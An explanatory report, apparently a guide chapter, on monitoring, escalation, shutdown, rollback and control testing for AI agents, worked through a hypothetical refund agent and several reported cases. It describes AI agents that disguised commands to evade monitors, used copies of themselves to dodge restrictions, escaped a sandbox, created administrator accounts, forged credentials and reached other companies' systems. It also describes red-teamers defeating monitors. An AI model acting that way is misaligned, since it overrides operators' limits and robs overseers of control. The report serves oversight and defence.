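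When *p* is very small, nearly everything depends on the false-positive rate. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add one true alert a day and leave the real share below 5%. Reducing false positives makes far more difference:

| False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 2 | 82% |

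At two minutes per alert, staff would spend about seven hours a day on the 209 alerts and one hour on the 29. False alerts may affect their attention even more than their time, because a person who finds about 22 false alerts for every real one has good reason to expect the next to be false. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

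The easiest way to cut false positives is to make the monitor less sensitive, but that lowers recall. If the false positive rate falls to 0.1% and recall to 60%, staff receive six true alerts and 20 false ones a day. They have much less to check, but the monitor misses four harmful refunds a day instead of one.

A second, more careful monitor can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose a language model reviews the 209 alerts from the first monitor and keeps 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Staff then receive about eight true alerts and 10 false ones, so 45% are real, but overall recall falls from 90% to 81%. The second model can examine each case at length because it receives only about 1% of all cases. OpenAI's newer system also works in stages, with the activation probes followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation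 and finally a human response.

The ratio of false alarms to real ones is even worse for rare disasters. The overnight fraud that could cost the retailer €2 million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on any given day. A daily test for it with a 1% false-positive rate would cause three or four false alarms a year, and more than 100 for each real fraud it caught. The night manager may stop believing the alarm, so the hourly cap on payments has to hold even if nobody responds to it.

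An organisation can estimate its false-positive rate by checking a sample of alerts. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of the harmful actions. In its work on models that cheat in tests, AISI revised a monitor several times to reduce false positives, then checked it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. The examples may be easier to detect than average, since people had found them.

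### Coverage

Recall describes only the activity that a monitor examines. Coverage is the share of all activity that it examines. If harmful actions are equally common everywhere, then:

*effective recall = coverage × recall*

Suppose the retailer's monitor catches 90% of the harmful refund requests it reads, but doesn't read the 20% of requests that arrive by telephone. Its effective recall is then 90% of 80%, or 72%. If a second monitor keeps 90% of the true alerts, and staff recognise 70% of those that reach them, the retailer identifies only 45% of the harmful requests. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer, because later filters can discard flagged attacks.

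The true figure could be lower still, because harm may not be spread evenly. Fraudsters who discover that nobody monitors telephone refunds will switch to that channel. If all ten harmful actions move there, effective recall falls to zero while coverage remains at 80%.

Random sampling avoids this weakness because nobody can predict which cases the monitor will read. A monitor that reads a random 5% of refunds with 90% recall has an effective recall of only 4.5%, so it would probably miss any single wrong payment. But if the same fault causes 100 wrong payments, the chance of catching at least one is about 99%. Sampling is therefore much better at catching repeated errors in a scoring model than a single destructive command from a coding agent.

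### Monitoring at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff used. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. It read sessions after they ended, including the agent's tool calls and reasoning, and passed suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that over five months the system examined tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

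Some of the behaviour it found was worrying. Agents had disguised commands to get past monitors, called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had found no sabotage or scheming, and that the agents mostly seemed too eager to finish their tasks.

OpenAI's monitor raises alerts on fewer than one in 10,000 runs. This rate doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because a monitor that misses a lot of misbehaviour also raises few alerts. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, but GovAI replies that this proves little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of each type of use that they monitor, the results of simulated attacks and how long detection takes.

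The share of agent traffic eligible for monitoring depends on which traffic is counted. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) is an account by David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, a safety research group, who spent three weeks inside OpenAI studying its monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. An estimated 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible. For agents that reached OpenAI's stronger models through its API, the estimate was only about 75% to 94%, with considerable uncertainty, according to Cross (2026) in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*.

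A monitor with 75% coverage and 90% recall would catch about 68% of harmful actions, and fewer if the unmonitored agents were riskier. They might well be riskier, as OpenAI said in March that the traffic it didn't monitor came mainly from custom and local setups, where other controls may also be missing.

Rein and Kaufman also found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but Cross notes that the evaluators have not verified this. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims that outside evaluators should test at AI companies. The first is that monitoring covers every internal use, which a figure for coding traffic alone can't establish.

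### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's reasoning, and information about how the company monitored its agents.

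It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the company's efforts to shut it down. One concern was how much agents could do without review. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* recounts that METR found agents working with permissions like an employee's and no strict requirement for human oversight. The report also collected 44 incidents in which agents cheated, exceeded their limits or deceived the people they worked for.

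The companies' monitors had caught many harmful actions, but they varied in quality, and agents could in principle disable or fool them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and planning. METR believes that if they had, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and that the same attack would be very hard for current models, whose reasoning is visible.

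That is good evidence for reading an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but weaker evidence that the monitors were adequate, because that conclusion depends on future models continuing to plan in readable text.

METR's agreements with the companies also limited what it could publish. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and all of them could remove confidential details. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell which ones had weak monitors.

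## Escalating, stopping and recovering

An alert limits harm only if it reaches someone who has the authority to stop the system and knows when to do so. The US broker Knight Capital received many warnings on 1 August 2012, but nobody acted on them, and it lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading.

### Knight Capital's 97 warnings

Knight had updated the software that split its customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the new orders activated it again. Power Peg no longer detected when an order had been filled, so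 it turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders on the market.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the order software and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails gave Knight a chance to find the fault before it cost any money, but the company had not designed them as alerts, and the staff who received them generally did not read them.

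Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers tried to repair this one while it kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

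Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The emails were probably less obvious among other messages that morning than they are in hindsight. The lack of guidance on when to disconnect is harder to excuse. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so even a hasty decision to stop could have saved most of it.

### An escalation path for the refund agent

The retailer can decide in advance what Knight's staff had to work out during the crisis. It should start with triggers specific enough that two people would agree on whether one has occurred, such as "three wrong refunds in a random sample of 20" rather than "unusual refunds". At the agent's usual error rate of 1 in 2,000, chance alone would produce three wrong refunds in fewer than one in a million such samples. Warehouse staff, customers, banks and the agent's supplier may notice trouble before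 monitoring detects it, so they need a single phone number to call.

Each trigger then needs a severity level, based on the harm that could follow if nothing changes. Three wrong refunds have cost only €120 so far, but a fault that affects every refund would cost €33,000 an hour. If the person on duty is unsure, they should choose the higher level and lower it later.

OpenAI missed several chances to escalate between May and July 2026 and is developing severity levels for its own agents. Its planned triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Basing these triggers on behaviour rather than damage is sensible because a failed escape attempt can be a serious warning even if it causes no loss.

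The retailer's path might look like this:

| Severity | Trigger | Who responds, and how soon | What they may stop without asking | If nobody answers | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One wrong refund | Refund team, next working day | That refund, if still unpaid | The case goes to the payments manager after two days | Refund team |
| Medium | Five refunds to one bank account | Payments manager on duty, within 30 minutes | Payments to that account, or all the agent's payments if the cause is unclear | The payment software holds further refunds to that account | Payments manager for the account; head of payments for the agent |
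| High | Three wrong refunds in a random sample of 20 | Payments manager and engineer on duty, within 5 minutes | All the agent's payments | A deputy gets the call after 5 minutes; the payment software suspends the agent after 10 | Head of payments, after a governance gate |
| Critical | A payment with no gateway record; customer records sent to an outsider; a change by the agent to its limits or monitor | The same two people and the head of security, at once | All access, for every copy of the agent | No answer needed: software suspends the agent before calling anyone | Heads of payments and security together, after a new risk assessment and a governance gate |

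Calls should go to whoever holds the relevant role that day, because a named manager may be on holiday or have left. One person should also lead the response. Otherwise the manager and the engineer may each assume that the other has suspended the agent, and it will keep making payments.

More people should have the power to stop the agent than to restart it, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a late one. Companies can easily do the reverse. The frameworks that Carlucci and colleagues studied named nobody who could narrow a deployment. The retailer should also promise not to penalise managers for stops that turn out to be unnecessary, or they may not use their authority.

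### Detecting, deciding and stopping

Time to containment has three parts:

*time to containment = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop*

Suppose a faulty update to the order database links every order to a stranger's card. The gateway checks each card against the same database, so every refund passes. The hourly cap does not help either, because the total paid out stays normal. At €800,000 a day, the retailer loses about €556 a minute. Its loss depends on how it handles each part:

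| Part | Prepared retailer | Loss | Unprepared retailer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 minutes: a test compares sampled refunds with the bank's record of who paid | €2,800 | 3 hours: customers start to complain | €100,000 |
| Decide | 3 minutes: the manager on duty has the authority | €1,700 | 2 hours 30 minutes: the manager tries to reach a director | €83,000 |
| Stop | 2 minutes: the manager uses a control that staff know | €1,100 | 30 minutes: an engineer looks for the right password | €17,000 |
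| Total | 10 minutes | €5,600 | 6 hours | €200,000 |

A better off-switch would save the unprepared retailer at most €17,000, while giving the manager authority to act would save about €82,000 and cost almost nothing. Without the breakdown, the retailer might spend its money on the less effective fix.

The measured period ends with the last wrong payment, which may come some time after the command to suspend the agent. After an incident, the retailer needs the times of the first wrong payment, the first alert, the decision and the last wrong payment to measure each part of that period.

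Faster responses only help with harm that builds up over time. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone on call to stop it.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In its August 2026 technical report on the models that escaped a test sandbox in July, OpenAI set out how staff should respond to alerts from its monitors. When the monitors find something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on software to end an evaluation when nobody answers the page.

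Knight's system kept running while engineers looked for the fault. Under OpenAI's rule, work stops unless staff can clear the alert, so they can pause an agent before they understand what it is doing.

Even under this rule, an agent can continue for an hour after a monitor has found the problem if the notification and the investigation each take the full 30 minutes. That would cost the retailer €33,000. An agent with stolen credentials could do far more damage, so the boundary has to limit what the agent can do during that hour.

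Pausing on doubt also interrupts harmless work. Suppose the retailer receives one alert a week about the refund agent as a whole, and 1 in 100 is real. A false stop lasts two hours and delays about 1,700 refunds. At 50 cents per delay in calls and complaints, it costs about €830. Suppose also that staff can clear three-quarters of the false alerts within 30 minutes, and that proving a real fault takes six hours. The yearly cost of three policies would then be:

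| Policy | False stops a year | Cost of false stops | Losses from real faults after the alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 51 | €42,900 | €0 | €42,900 |
| Pause after 30 minutes unless staff clear the alert | 13 | €10,700 | €8,700 | €19,400 |
| Continue until staff prove a fault | 0 | €0 | €104,000 | €104,000 |

The 30-minute rule is cheapest here because staff can clear most false alerts quickly and half an hour of wrong refunds costs only about €17,000. If half an hour could cost €2 million, stopping at once would be far cheaper.

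The result also depends on how many false alerts the monitor raises. If alerts came daily but the number of real faults stayed the same, the rule would cost about €85,000 a year, not much less than waiting for proof. Staff would probably also investigate less carefully. The retailer would do better to fix the monitor than to relax the rule.

For OpenAI, a pause may leave expensive computers idle and delay research, while an escaped agent can harm other companies. OpenAI published the rule without estimating how many harmless experiments it would interrupt. If that number is high, staff will feel pressure to declare alerts false just before the 30-minute deadline. Someone outside the affected project should therefore review a sample of the alerts that staff clear.

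### Stopping every part of the system

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said in September 2026 that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Few agents have a single switch that stops everything. The refund agent, for example, may run as several copies, with payments waiting in a queue and failed calls set to retry.

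The most direct way to stop the faulty agent is to revoke its credentials, but a tool that checks only a credential's expiry time will accept it until it expires. If credentials last 15 minutes, the agent could pay out another €8,300 after the manager revokes them. The payment software therefore needs its own setting to refuse every call from the agent. An agent with wide access may also have created other ways to gain access. After the July 2026 escape, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had made.

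Staff also need a way to halt a whole class of jobs. Stopping one copy of the refund agent achieves little if the others have the same fault, and a queued payment can still go out after every copy has stopped. OpenAI had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. It blocked the evaluation involved on 20 July, the day after the alert. Staff reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found another version and shut it down. OpenAI is developing software to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or evaluation type.

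### Falling back to people and simple rules

Customers keep asking for refunds while the agent is off. About 833 requests arrive in an average hour. If 20 employees each handle 12 an hour, they can deal with 240, and the queue grows by almost 600 an hour.

A simple rule can handle many of the requests. For instance, ordinary software could pay refunds of up to €50 if the carrier has scanned the parcel and neither the website nor a shop has already paid. If 60% of requests qualify, 333 an hour remain for staff, and the queue grows by only 93 an hour. The rule would not detect the old jumper in the jacket's parcel, so the retailer should use it only for short periods.

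The fallback must not rely on the part that failed. If the order database has linked orders to the wrong cards, the simple rule would pay the wrong people just as quickly as the agent did. In that case, the retailer has to stop all automatic refunds and tell customers when to expect their money.

### Rolling back and preserving evidence

Rolling back means returning to an earlier version that worked. The retailer needs to save the model version, instructions, tool settings and gateway policy together, because old instructions may not work with a new tool. A full rollback is impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the old model, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing one.

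Knight's rollback made things worse because the company's engineers had not found the cause. They assumed the new code was at fault, but the problem came from a server that lacked it. Disconnecting the system first would have given them time to test that assumption without sending more orders.

Rolling back data is even riskier. If the retailer restores last night's copy of the order database, it loses the record of every refund paid since then, and the gateway may let customers claim those refunds again. Staff should add the missing refunds from the payment software's ledger before anyone switches payments back on.

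Staff also need to preserve evidence before they repair anything. Restarting a machine can erase its working memory, and reinstalling its software can erase the files that show what the agent did. It is usually safest to disconnect the machine, copy its memory, disks and logs to storage that the agent cannot reach, and then rebuild it. But staff should not let wrong payments continue while they make a perfect copy.

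Files that agents leave behind can also be dangerous. On 19 July 2026, agents running a different OpenAI model found the means to forge administrator credentials in files that earlier agents had left in a shared service, and used it to regain administrator access. Responders should therefore replace every key an agent might have seen, not only those it is known to have used.

### When stopping does harm

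Suspending the refund agent makes honest customers wait for their money. If a public benefits agency suspended a faulty scoring model and payments stopped, families could be left without money for food. The agency's safest response might be to keep paying existing claimants last month's amount and correct any errors later. This would overpay some people, but they could probably manage a later correction more easily than a missed payment.

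A stop can also leave a task half done. If an agent cancels a customer's order and loses access before it can pay the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. For multi-step tasks, developers should mark points where the agent can stop safely and record which steps it has completed, so that staff can finish the task or undo it. When a fault is severe, staff should stop the agent immediately and sort out the unfinished tasks afterwards.

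Attackers can exploit automatic stops too. If five refunds to one account suspend the entire agent, someone who knows this could shut down refunds on the busiest day of the year by getting five small purchases refunded. This is why an unanswered medium alert in the retailer's table blocks only the account concerned.

### Telling people outside

The retailer's first outside call should be to its bank. The retailer's hazard analysis found no procedure for recalling a payment, and any delay gives recipients more time to withdraw the money. It should then call the affected customers and the agent's supplier, whose other clients may have the same fault. One person should handle these calls so that the engineers can keep working.

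Some organisations must also report incidents to the authorities. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems. The two US state laws below cover developers of frontier models, which those laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
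| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough to believe so reasonably; 24 hours in the same emergencies as California | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, generally to national authorities | 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

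AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute that sets California's deadlines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its starting date. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) is the source for the RAISE Act. The EU deadlines come from the AI Act as adopted in 2024. They are outer limits, because a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the high-risk rules.

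The two states define a critical safety incident narrowly and in almost identical terms. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox without deceiving or physically hurting anyone may therefore fall outside both laws, even if the escape was a serious near miss.

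Under New York's RAISE Act, the 72 hours for reporting an incident can begin once a developer knows enough to believe that one has occurred, even if it has not yet reached a formal conclusion. The escalation log should therefore record when responders learned each important fact. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act in November 2026.

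In the EU, serious incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The hypothetical lender built its own scoring model, so it would have to report as the provider if, for example, the model unlawfully discriminated against applicants of one ethnic origin. The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Some reports will go to the EU's AI Office, which supervises systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model under the July 2026 amendment, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

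None of the three laws is likely to cover the refund agent. The retailer may still have duties under data-protection law if customer records leak, and under its contracts with banks and suppliers. It should list the deadlines for these duties beside the severity table so that staff don't have to search for them during an incident.

### Restarting

The person who approves a restart should not be someone whose sales suffer while the agent is off. The approver needs evidence that staff have found the cause, that the repair works on the cases that went wrong, and that the agent no longer has any access it gained during the incident. If the cause remains unknown, the agent could return with less freedom, for example by drafting refunds for a person to approve.

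The search for a cause should extend beyond the fault that surfaced. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that problem, but the SEC found that it did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The retailer should likewise ask which of its other checks rely on the order database.

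OpenAI approves restarts for one workload at a time, subject to conditions on the network, prompts and monitoring. After the July escape, it did not automatically clear cybersecurity evaluations to resume, even lower-risk ones. This is slower than restarting everything at once, but it means a fault that staff have missed can affect only part of the work.

Clearing the backlog can cause further problems. After a six-hour stop with no fallback, about 5,000 refunds worth €200,000 would be waiting. If the agent tried to pay them all at once, it would hit the hourly cap of €100,000 and block new customers' refunds as well. New refunds use about €33,000 of the cap each hour, which leaves about €67,000 for the backlog, so clearing it would take three hours. Raising the cap would be quicker, but it would loosen a limit when the retailer has the least reason to trust the agent.

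## Testing the controls before they are needed

The retailer's escalation table gives the payments manager five minutes to respond to a high-severity alert. To find out whether the manager can do that, someone has to raise a test alert at three in the morning and time the response. The payment cap, the monitor and the backups need similar tests.

### Design and operation

Auditors separate the design of a control from its operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect the harm when working as intended. It operates effectively if it worked as intended each time it was needed over some period.

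An auditor can test both the design and the operation of a rule that a person must approve refunds above €200. To test the design, the auditor reads the gateway's policy and looks for harmful refunds it would let through. If the policy considers each payment separately, five refunds of €180 on one €900 order need no approval, which is a design fault even if the software applies the rule reliably. To test the operation, the auditor picks 60 refunds above €200 from the last quarter, checks that a person approved each one, and submits a €250 test refund to see whether the gateway holds it. These checks could reveal that an engineer switched the rule off for the Christmas rush and forgot to switch it back on.

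Organisations can check a control's design in an afternoon with little more than documents, so they are tempted to stop there. Knight Capital's $2 million account limit would have looked fine on a list of controls, but it was not connected to the software that sent the orders.

### Four tests

The retailer should set each pass mark before the test, because a team that has just seen a disappointing result will find reasons to call it good enough.

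| Test | Pass mark | Typical false reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary: attempt forbidden actions with the agent's own credential | The software refuses every one, and a permitted action succeeds | Every call fails because the test credential has expired |
| Monitor: plant actions known to be harmful | Recall is at least 85%, after allowing for chance | The monitor catches copies of past incidents that its builders used to tune it |
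| Escalation: raise an unannounced alert and time the response | Someone answers within 5 minutes, and no payment goes out after 10 | A drill on a Tuesday morning that everyone expected |
| Backup: rebuild the order database on a separate machine | It works within four hours, with at most an hour of orders missing | A nightly message that the backup "completed successfully" |

**The boundary** needs testing before every run, because it can change between runs. After the July 2026 escape, OpenAI concluded that it is not enough to establish a security guarantee once. Gaps open through human error or through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. OpenAI recommends that organisations use their own AI agents to keep trying to break their most important restrictions. The refund agent runs continuously, so the retailer could run its test at every restart and every night. The permitted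 action might be a €1 refund on a test order. The test has to run against the live settings, since a staging copy may have stricter ones.

**The monitor's recall** is hard to measure with a few cases. If the retailer plants 50 harmful refunds and the monitor catches 45, the measured recall is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. If it catches 270 of 300, the range narrows to between 86% and 93%, and the monitor passes. As with the false claims planted to test reviewers, the payment software must refuse to pay the planted refunds. The retailer should count a refund as caught only if a person recognises it as harmful, because an alert gives no protection if someone dismisses it.

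Old incidents make useful test cases, but catching them is weak evidence that a monitor will catch new ones. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its agents broke into another company's systems in July. That may well be true, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring because of that incident, when it already knew what the behaviour looked like. At the retailer, someone who did not build the monitor should write some of the planted cases and keep them secret from the people who did.

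The hypothetical lender can test its income check in the same way, by planting applications with annual incomes entered in the monthly field. If the planted applicants all earn €30,000 a year, the check will catch every error, so the testers also need to include people who earn €12,500 or less, whose errors it misses.

**An escalation drill** should continue until the last payment has gone out, because queued refunds can still be paid after the manager presses the button. The drill therefore has to stop the real agent. A two-minute stop delays about 28 refunds and costs about €14, at the 50 cents per delayed refund assumed earlier. In some drills the manager should deliberately not answer, to test whether the deputy's phone rings and whether the payment software suspends the agent automatically.

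Someone who did not set up the backups should test restoring from them, using only the written instructions. Otherwise the test may succeed only because one engineer remembers a password that nobody wrote down. The retailer also learns from the test how large a fallback it needs, since more than 3,300 refund requests will arrive during the rebuild if it takes four hours.

### Layers that fail together

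No control passes its tests perfectly, so organisations place several in a row. Suppose two monitors each examine every refund, either can stop a payment, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. If their misses are independent, both miss the same refund in only 1% of cases:

*0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01*

Monitors that read the same records and learned from the same past frauds are unlikely to be independent. Reliability engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction of each layer's failures, β, comes from causes that defeat every layer at once. The rest strike each layer separately. If each layer's miss rate is *p*, the chance that both miss is:

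*βp + ((1 − β)p)²*

With β at 20%, that gives:

*0.20 × 0.10 + (0.80 × 0.10)² = 0.02 + 0.0064 = 0.0264*

The two monitors together miss about 2.6% of harmful refunds, more than two and a half times the figure for independent ones. The refund agent takes about 3,650 harmful actions a year, so the difference is easy to see:

| Monitors | Shared fraction | Harmful refunds missed | Missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
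| Two | 0% | 1.0% | 37 |
| Two | 20% | 2.6% | 96 |
| Three | 20% | 2.1% | 75 |
| Two | 5% | 1.4% | 51 |

A third monitor would cut the misses to about four a year if all three were independent. With a fifth of failures shared, it would cut them only to 75, and adding more monitors could never bring them below 73, because every monitor would still miss the shared 2%. Making the two existing monitors less alike would reduce misses more than adding another.

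The retailer can look for shared causes of failure by asking what single thing would disable both controls in each pair. One supplier may host the gateway and the monitor, so an outage would stop both. One administrator may be able to change the settings of both with a single credential. The agent and the model that reviews it may be versions of the same underlying model and miss the same errors. Staff can then switch off the shared part in a test and see what still works.

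OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation. For its riskiest work, it is adding separate network restrictions around the sandbox and the wider group of computers, so that one mistake should not open both.

The 20% is an assumption, and the retailer would struggle to measure the real figure. In a test with 100 planted harmful refunds, it should expect one to get past both monitors if they are independent, and two or three if β is 20%. But even if β is 20%, there is about a one in four chance that no more than one gets past both, so the test could easily make the monitors look independent. Nuclear engineers estimate β from pooled records of similar pumps and valves at many plants. AI monitors are too new and too varied for a comparable pool of records.

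The fraction is also unstable. A fraudster who finds a claim that gets past both monitors will keep sending it, so joint misses become more common than earlier tests suggested. A shared cause such as an outage removes all the protection at once, perhaps for a weekend, so the harm is concentrated in that period rather than spread evenly over the year.

### Anthropic's checklist for evaluation partners

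In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Its models had reached real computer systems from a partner's misconfigured test environment, and Anthropic found that it had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment itself. The practices can be adapted for the refund agent:

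| Anthropic's practice | Reason for it | The retailer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Use a hardened sandbox that by default connects only to the model; keep the access keys outside; verify this before every evaluation | An open connection can go unnoticed | Before every start, confirm that the agent reaches only the gateway and holds no payment key |
| Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, offline and under close supervision, and stop and report if it gets out | Thousands of runs may find a flaw that a few would miss | Let a copy of the agent attempt forbidden refunds on payment software that moves no money |
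| Confirm that every task is solvable in principle | A blocked agent often looks for another way | Make sure the agent has a permitted way to handle a customer whose card has expired |
| State in every prompt what is in and out of scope, as instructions | A false statement about the environment can mislead the model | Write "do not pay any other account" instead of "you cannot pay any other account" |
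| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic; end the run and alert a person if it leaves its scope | A review afterwards comes too late | Suspend the agent when a payment breaks policy |

The solvability check is the least obvious of these, but OpenAI's findings support it. In the evaluation behind its July escape, 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones its agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

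A model can ignore the written scope, but the scope also gives the monitor a definite line to enforce.

Anthropic also follows the practices internally. It ran automated monitors over records of its recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Faults like these are a good reason to check how controls operate as well as how they are designed.

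The checklist is incomplete as a test plan. It doesn't specify the monitor's minimum recall, how soon a run must end, or how Anthropic will confirm that partners do what they have promised.

### Assurance cases

Test results do not add up to a conclusion by themselves. An assurance case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim, often a claim about safety, with every assumption written down. British regulators have long required such cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. A small one for the refund agent might look like this:

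- **Claim:** a fault in the agent can cost at most €200,000.
- **Supporting claim:** the payment software pays out no more than €100,000 in any 60 minutes. *Evidence:* the nightly boundary test.
- **Supporting claim:** someone stops the agent within two hours of the first wrong payment. *Evidence:* the last four drills, each of which took less than 10 minutes.
- **Assumption:** every refund goes through the payment software. *Evidence:* a daily comparison with the bank's records.

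Writing the argument out like this exposes a gap that nobody would have noticed in a folder of successful test reports. The drills began with an alert, but the claim covers the time from the first wrong payment. If the monitor misses the fault and customers start to complain three hours later, the retailer has already broken its own limit. It must either test detection as well or make a weaker claim.

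Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA and a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The loss of Nimrod XV230 in 2006 supports her argument. The British military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the case had become a paper exercise because those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

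Critics also object that there is no agreed way to combine the strength of each branch into an overall level of confidence, so a tidy diagram can hide one very weak branch. Both objections are serious, but they apply at least as much to the unwritten argument that every organisation relies on when it releases a system. The retailer can reduce the bias by asking someone with no stake in the agent to write the case against it and keeping that document next to the original.

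### Outside audits

Illinois is the first US state to require an outside check of AI developers' controls. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance and assess their internal controls. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain each deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. Failing to have the audit done can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

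The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as a shift from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works. The engrossed bill only partly supports this reading. It calls for a "detailed assessment" of internal controls but doesn't require the auditor to plant harmful actions or time a shutdown, and it refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any. The developer also writes the safety framework and chooses its risk thresholds, so it could comply fully with a weak framework.

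The same version has sensible protections for the auditor's independence. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. A federal draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that do these audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of a similar arrangement.

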